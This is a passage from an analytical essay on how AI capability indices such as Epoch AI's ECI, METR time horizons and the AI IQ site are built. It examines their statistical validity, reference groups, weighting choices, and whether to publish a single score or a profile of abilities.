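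METR has also been running out of hard tasks. In its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR acknowledges that even the enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones.

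Part of the difficulty is that a program can check only some kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's trends come mostly from programming and mathematics, and it notes that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Most benchmarks and most of METR's tasks also test checkable work, so agreement between them is weak evidence about models' judgement.

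### Separation from safety and from single skills

If a score for general ability correlates strongly with everything, including things it isn't meant to measure, then either the score is too broad or the other tests don't measure what their names suggest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found the second problem in many AI safety benchmarks. They extracted the first principal component from a set of capability benchmarks, scored each model on it, and correlated those scores with results on the safety benchmarks.

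Scores on many of the safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge of ethics, correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do better on such a test, and present the result as progress on safety. The study called this safetywashing and recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report the correlation with capability. Measures of social bias, however, had little relation to capability, and more capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

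A safety test that correlates highly with capability adds little to a general score, and we can't use those data to separate truthfulness from capability. The test may still be useful, since more capable models may really be more truthful. TruthfulQA also loaded substantially on the general factor in Federiakin's analysis of the older Hugging Face leaderboard, alongside tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

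A later paper, *AI Cartography*, removed the general factor from benchmark scores and examined what explained the remainder. For instruction-following, the remainder had almost no relation to model size but a strong and consistent relation to instruction tuning. Instruction tuning also went with a lower remainder on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, though less consistently. Neither size nor any type of tuning had much effect on the remainder for BBH. In these data, then, instruction-following is a separate skill, while BBH mostly measures what the other benchmarks already do.

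Epoch AI has begun to publish separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each benchmark keeps the difficulty and slope it has in the general index, and the software re-estimates each language model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160 does as well at maths as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

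These scores can show that a model is unusually strong in one field, but they are a poor test of whether abilities in different fields are separate. The maths and software benchmarks are also part of the general index, so the scores are bound to agree with it to some extent. The method also scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If models improved twice as fast at maths as at everything else, the long-run trends in these scores wouldn't show it.

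The cybersecurity score is more promising because it draws on 34 benchmarks not in the general index. Comparing the two scores across models of the same generation would show whether general capability carries over to a field the index barely covers. Some caution is still needed because Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the cyber and general benchmarks in a joint fit.

### Predicting results on new tasks

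Testing on held-back data guards against statistical models that fit well only because they are flexible. *AI Cartography* compared six possible structures by how well they predicted answers they had not been fitted to. It measured this with AUC, which is how often a question that a language model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

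A single general factor reached an AUC of 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. The most flexible structure, which also let those separate factors correlate, had the best fit (an RMSEA of 0.04) but an AUC of only 0.77, so choosing a structure by fit alone would have meant choosing a much worse predictor.

This result doesn't show that a general factor is needed, however, because six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also reached 0.95. The predictions were for more answers on the same benchmarks, and a model's other answers on a benchmark are a good guide to those. Showing that the general factor is needed would require testing its predictions on tasks a model hasn't taken.

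Kearns ran such a test in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities" model with two steps:

capability = weight × log(number of parameters) + what size does not explain

transformed score = weighted sum of capabilities + measurement error.

Kearns's model includes terms for both language model size and measurement error. Ordinary factor analysis has no term for size, and the principal components used in the observational scaling laws of Ruan and colleagues have none for measurement error. On the same transformed scores, Kearns's model did better than factor analysis on AIC, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters (218,743 against 222,038, where lower is better). It did slightly worse on the usual fit indices, with an RMSEA of 0.068 against 0.062, so the case for including size depends on which index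 one trusts.

To test prediction, Kearns held out one of the 19 BBH subtasks at a time and estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the models with the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask to estimate how those capabilities related to the score, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. This is a demanding test because it requires extrapolating from weaker models to stronger ones, as a forecaster has to do.

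The structured model had a lower average squared error than the principal components, but not significantly lower. Its error was lower on 12 of the 19 subtasks, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 18% of the time. One subtask, working out what time of day a person could have done something, accounts for 70% of the difference in the averages. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the principal components, so there is no good reason to think that either method predicts better.

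Both methods beat model size alone on all 19 subtasks, a much clearer result. But both used five dimensions, so the result supports a profile of capabilities and not necessarily a single number. All the subtasks are also multiple-choice and come from one benchmark, so a held-out subtask differs less from the others than a new benchmark would.

### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

Krumdick and colleagues ran a broader test with WILD, their collection of 65 language models' answers to questions from 163 tasks. They repeatedly picked 55 models at random, used those models' answers to estimate each question's properties, and treated the other ten as new models. For each new model, their method selected a question, checked whether the answer was right, updated the estimate of the model's abilities, and used that estimate to select the next question. It then predicted the model's scores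 on 112 tasks from which it had used no questions.

After 16 questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 questions, by less than 6. Some of this error is unavoidable because the researchers checked each prediction against 128 questions. The score of a model with a true success rate of 50% will miss that rate by about 3.5 points on average over 128 questions through chance alone.

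The choice of questions affects the cost of testing as well as its accuracy. Having GPT-4o answer an average question about tables with errors in them costs 60 times as much as having it answer a multiple-choice question about world religions. The researchers cut the text needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000 by weighing how informative each question was against its expected length. Picking questions at random took almost 400,000 tokens. Asking the cheapest questions didn't work because they were not informative enough.

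This is the best evidence so far that general dimensions predict performance on tasks a model hasn't taken, but it has limits. The method predicted the ten new models' performance using the other 55 models' results on the same tasks. If nobody had run a task, its difficulty would be unknown. The researchers also split the 163 tasks at random, although they come from only 27 datasets, so a held-out task could closely resemble one used for questions. The main results exclude reasoning models, though a preliminary analysis of those models points the same way.

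### Gain over simpler predictors

A single general score is most useful when little else is known about a model, and it loses its advantage as more direct results become available. When Krumdick and colleagues chose a fixed set of questions in advance, a method that estimated a single ability predicted as well as their three-dimensional one up to about 32 questions. Beyond that, the extra dimensions helped. With 1,024 questions, a plain regression fitted separately for each target task predicted better than both.

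These comparisons leave out the simplest baseline, release date. Kearns compared capability estimates with model size, Ho and colleagues compared theirs with individual benchmarks, and Krumdick and colleagues used regressions and averages of earlier answers. Release dates are easy to find and predict most benchmark scores fairly well. If an index adds little to that prediction, a buyer could choose the newest model from a large developer.

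### Performance outside benchmarks

Few studies have compared a capability index with how models do in ordinary use. The most direct attempt is by a commentator, Naam (2026), who converted ECI scores into METR time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the ECI-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models at the start of September 2026, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, while the company figures correspond to about 12 and 9 minutes.

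With a gap that large, nobody should treat a converted ECI score as the length of real job a model can be trusted with. The gap is weaker evidence against the index itself, because the conversion relies on METR's tasks and the gap could come from the difference between those tidy test tasks and messy office work. If the gap were the same for every model, the ECI would still rank them correctly.

The 80% threshold may also exaggerate it. Naam acknowledges that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them can't be done by anyone, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at all. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, a result that is harder to explain away. A fixed share of impossible tasks could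 slow that growth too, but the size of the effect depends on the share, which is unknown.

GDPval, which uses tasks from many occupations, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, are among the benchmarks closest to paid work. Both are inputs to the ECI, so a correlation between either one and the published index is weak evidence that the index predicts performance on such work. Epoch AI could refit the index without them, then predict each model's results on them, once from the refitted index and once from its release date. The difference in accuracy would show how much better the index predicts these results than release date does.

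## Turning the factor into a published quotient

A factor score has no natural unit. It gives a model's position relative to other models, such as 1.4 standard deviations above average, and a publisher has to turn that position into a number readers can use. How the publisher does this can change a model's score or rank even when its benchmark results stay the same.

A model's quotient depends on the reference group it is compared with. Suppose a model's capability is 164 on some scale. If all models released since 2023 average 140 with a standard deviation of 12, the model is two standard deviations above average, which is 130 on an IQ-style scale. If this year's models average 158 with a standard deviation of 6, the same model gets 115. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which group the publisher used. The score also falls over time if the publisher keeps adding stronger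 models to the group. A fixed, dated group, such as all models released in 2025, prevents that.

Epoch AI sets the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fixing the values of two models and placing the others relative to them, so the index needs no reference group. Neither approach compares models with people.

### Human IQ points without human test-takers

AI IQ, a website by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, puts models on a human scale. By May 2026 it had estimated IQs for more than 50 models from 12 benchmarks, which it groups into four "dimensions". VentureBeat (2026) describes the method. The last column below assumes that benchmarks count equally within their dimension.

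| Dimension | Benchmarks | Weight of each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | 12.5% |
| Mathematical | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, FrontierMath Tier 4, AIME, ProofBench | 6.25% |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Verified, SciCode | 8.3% |
| Academic | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, GPQA Diamond | 8.3% |

The site first converts each raw score into an implied IQ, using a separate curve for each benchmark. It caps the IQ a model can get from benchmarks that are easy or whose answers may have leaked. The published IQ is the plain average of the four dimension scores. A model needs results in at least two dimensions, and missing results lower its score. This penalty removes any advantage from hiding a bad result, but it also lowers the scores of models that nobody has tested fully.

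The curves are the weak point. According to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*, Shea designed them, and the site describes them as calibrated by hand. If every curve made IQs ten points too high, the ranking wouldn't change, so the benchmark results wouldn't reveal the mistake. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the IQs.

Read literally, AI IQ's scores rank models against the human population. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led in May with about 136, which only one person in 120 exceeds. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, had about 75, which would put it below roughly 95% of people. Digital Today points out that the scores do not come from a human IQ test. Another site, TrackingAI, gives models one, the Mensa Norway puzzles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 there and about 131 on AI IQ.

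VentureBeat reports that reactions on social media were divided. One supporter found the charts easier to follow than another giant leaderboard table, and a second thought they matched personal experience. Critics objected that AI abilities are too uneven for one number. One commentator noted that GPT-5.5 had reached the ceiling of MMLU-Pro but still failed half of ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Another complained that the site doesn't fully disclose how Shea made or checked the curves. It shows their shapes, but the raw data and exact formulas are not public.

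More openness wouldn't supply the missing human data. An IQ gives a person's place among other people on the same test, so converting a model's score to an IQ requires the average and spread of human scores. Suppose adults in general average 40% on a test, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that scores 70% is 1.5 standard deviations above average, which gives an IQ of about 122. If the only people tested were mathematics graduates, who average 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same score would give an IQ of 105.

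The norm group would also have to be large. Only about eight in 1,000 typical adults would have an IQ above 136, so even a sample of 1,000 would give only a rough estimate of the benchmark score that corresponds to that IQ. Many of AI IQ's benchmarks are also unsuitable for norming. Almost every adult would score zero on FrontierMath, for example, so it could not distinguish an IQ of 90 from one of 110.

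Test conditions matter as much as the sample. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for one model on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests. The second set-up may be the fairer comparison because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, but that is a judgement. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of the levels. This is a proper human comparison because it uses the same levels and a stated group, and it doesn't require converting scores to IQ points.

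Even with a good norm group, a score doesn't necessarily imply the same things about a model as it does about a person. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. A person's puzzle score is useful evidence about their other abilities because the norms come from people, whose abilities are correlated in a particular way that may not hold for models.

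### How weights decide close ranks

AI IQ gives its four dimensions equal weight, which sounds neutral but is still a choice. Take two models and two tests.

| Model | Maths | Writing | Equal weights | 40% maths, 60% writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 65 | 62 |
| B | 60 | 68 | 64 | 64.8 |

Model A scores higher overall when maths and writing have equal weight, but lower when writing counts for 60%. The order flips if the weight on maths drops below 47.4%. Nobody can defend 50% over 47% as the correct weight for maths, so a publisher should treat the two models as tied overall and report that Model A is clearly better at maths and the other model is clearly better at writing.

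Weights derived from the factor are not neutral. The usual estimate of a factor score weights each standardised test in proportion to its loading divided by one minus the loading squared. A test with a loading of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.19, or 4.7, while a test with a loading of 0.6 gets 0.6 / 0.64, or 0.94. The first counts about five times as much because it is a more precise indicator of what the tests share. The second has little effect on the factor score, even if it measures something users need, such as following instructions.

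A test's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence on the quotient. If one test has a standard deviation of 20 points and another has 5, and their scores are unrelated, the first accounts for 94% of the variance in an equally weighted average. Standardising the scores first fixes this, but many leaderboards average raw percentages.

For buyers, weights based on use may be better than equal or statistical weights. Version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis gave 30% each to agents and general ability, and 20% each to coding and scientific reasoning. The research firm SemiAnalysis went further with GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that they deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, in effect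 giving them a weight of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering. That ranking suits buyers who share SemiAnalysis' priorities, but a software company could reasonably want a different one.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

A weighted arithmetic mean lets a model compensate for a weakness with a strength. The geometric mean and the harmonic mean allow less of this. For three scores, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, and the harmonic mean is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If one model scores 90, 90 and 10 and another scores 60 on all three, the first has the higher arithmetic mean (63.3 against 60) but a lower geometric mean (43.3 against 60) and a lower harmonic mean (24.5 against 60).

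| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 10 | 63 | 43 | 25 |
| 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The uneven model scores higher on the ordinary average and much lower on the other two. Which result is more useful depends on the work. If the tasks are separate and a user can send the third kind of task to another model, the uneven model is the better choice. If a single job has three steps that each need a different ability, and the scores are chances of success, the uneven model finishes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8%, of jobs and the even one finishes 22%.

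This question came up over a score that isn't based on a factor. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with at least the range of mental abilities, and the skill in using them, that a well-educated adult has. Its score gives 10% weight to each of ten areas from the main hierarchical theory of human abilities: knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, holding information in mind, storing it for the long term, retrieving it later, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%.

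A model's score doesn't change when other models enter or leave the comparison, because the areas come from a theory of human abilities and the researchers fixed the weights themselves. The method can also reveal an ability that every model lacks, which factor analysis can't do, because a test on which all models score zero has no variance to analyse. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are harder to justify, because nothing in the theory implies that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning.

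Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the average hides such gaps. Fourati instead averages a family of means, from the arithmetic through the geometric to the harmonic. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

A single score of zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero too, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive floor. GPT-5's published geometric mean of 16% is consistent with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean would be about 39% and the combined score about 36%. A test with a few dozen questions can't distinguish 1% from a millionth, yet the choice between them changes the combined score by half.

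Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its memory storage score. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, at 61%, but its geometric mean would be about 55% rather than 16%.

The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the areas. GPT-5 scores 60% for hearing because it recognises speech perfectly and tells voices apart fairly well, but it scores zero on phonetics, rhythm and music. Applying the geometric mean to these five skills lowers the hearing score to about 1%. The more skills a designer splits an area into, the more likely it is that one of them will score zero. An ordinary weighted average doesn't have this problem as long as the parts keep the same total weight.

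As outside support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, closer to 24% than to 58%. But a benchmark percentage depends on how hard its designers made the questions, so a match between two percentages is weak evidence. The argument from human psychology is not much stronger. Fourati points out that people's abilities correlate, but a correlation doesn't show that a weakness in one cancels a strength in another, and human IQ tests also add up scores across different tasks. The practical suggestion to publish the ordinary average and a stricter one together is better. A large gap between them gives readers a reason to look for a serious weakness.

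### Publishing a profile

A profile shows where a model is weak. Epoch AI's subject scores, which use the ECI's scale, are the simplest example. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has 164 overall but 167 in software engineering, so it ranks below GPT-6 Astra overall but above it for a software company. Newer versions of both models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now top the general index.

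As Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains, the scores reflect how hard tasks are for AI models on average. Astra's scores of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software therefore mean that it is further ahead of other models in mathematics. They don't mean that mathematics is easier for Astra than programming in any human sense.

Subject scores are also less certain than general ones because they use fewer results. Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for a subject score. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeatedly draws a model's results at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. With only two results, half of these draws contain the same benchmark twice, so the resulting interval is only a rough estimate. A 3-point lead for one model could easily be noise. A pattern across generations is better evidence, and most generations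 of Claude have done better in software engineering than their general scores suggest. The mathematics gap has been less stable, shrinking to a point or less for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

In 2026, researchers extended the ECI to four separate skills and placed nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of experts, on the same scales. They named each skill after the benchmarks most closely tied to it: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks), and legacy question-answering. The four-skill version predicted held-out benchmark scores much better than a single scale.

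How the best models compare with people depends heavily on the skill. In late August 2026, they were above every human tier in scientific knowledge, around the level of a skilled generalist on long tasks, and below the experts on abstract puzzles. Averaging these into a single human-equivalent number would give a level that describes none of them. People came out ahead on legacy question-answering only because nobody had run current models on the old tests that define this skill.

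The profile is less reliable than it looks. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and at first repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of skills. The researchers got a consistent set by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six, while fitting the scores equally well. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles, but in the other six they had probably passed that level.

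ADeLe, another method, builds a profile of a model's abilities by first rating the tasks. A language model uses written rubrics to rate each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the task is. The tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if it solves 90% of tasks at level 2 for logical reasoning, half at level 3 and 15% at level 4, its ability is 3.

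The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores, so new results can change every model's value. Because ADeLe sets demand by rubric instead, a model keeps its profile whichever others an evaluator compares it with. An evaluator can also rate a new task before any model has tried it, which can help predict success on that task. However, all of these results depend on the rubrics. If two questions get the same demand rating but models do much worse on one, perhaps because the other resembles common training material, the ability estimates depend on which kind of question the evaluator happened to use.

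### One number or several

The best argument for a single number is that people need to compare models and few will read 18 scales. By VentureBeat's count, at least 14 major companies offer models, and each publishes the benchmarks that suit it. One independent score lets a buyer reduce 50 models to a shortlist. A buyer with a particular job in mind should make the final choice by testing models on that job, but few buyers can test all 50.

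A single number is also the easiest way to follow progress over years, since individual benchmarks don't stay useful that long. Using the ECI, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved more than twice as fast as other models. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic uses its own version to check whether progress is accelerating, by dividing the trend's recent slope by its earlier slope. A profile would split the same data into several noisier trends. But a change in the mix of benchmarks can look like an acceleration in the combined trend.

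A newspaper can print a single number, but readers will guess what it means from its name and size. Epoch AI compares the ECI's purpose to that of an IQ test, while stressing that the values mean nothing by themselves. The values still look like IQs. About one person in 185,000 would have an IQ of 166, but GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 does not measure rarity. A scale with values in the thousands, or one that starts at zero, would be harder to mistake for IQ. Epoch AI also makes ECI values more concrete for readers by publishing a chart that converts them into expected scores on each benchmark.

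The strongest argument against a single number is that models have uneven abilities, and some weaknesses matter more than their effect on an average suggests. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. A user who relies on a model for facts needs that figure whatever the overall score. Defenders of a single number can reply that the general factor is strong, so a model with a high score is usually better at most things. Publishing the score with the few results that depart most from what it predicts would address both points. Cost should also appear beside the score, since Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index in September but cost about 40% less per task.

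False precision is easier to fix. In May, the top four models on AI IQ scored about 136, 132, 131 and 131. If each of a model's four dimension scores has an independent standard error of 4 points, their average has a standard error of 2, and the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 2.8. A gap would then have to be about 5.5 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and the gap between first and fourth place is only about 5. Publishing whole numbers, intervals and the probability that one model is ahead of another would fix most of this problem. It wouldn't correct errors in the calibration curves, which averaging can't remove if the curves are all biased in the same direction.

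A prominent number also gives developers a target. Under the equal weights assumed above, raising a model's implied IQ by 16 points on one ARC-AGI test would add 2 points to its AI IQ, enough to overtake a close rival. A larger battery reduces the gain from improving on any one test, and private questions make it harder to train on the answers. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses a private set of questions for AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Developers can still train a model on the same type of task, so a rise in the index is more convincing when the model also improves on tests outside the index.

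A relative score can't show whether the best model is good enough for a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.
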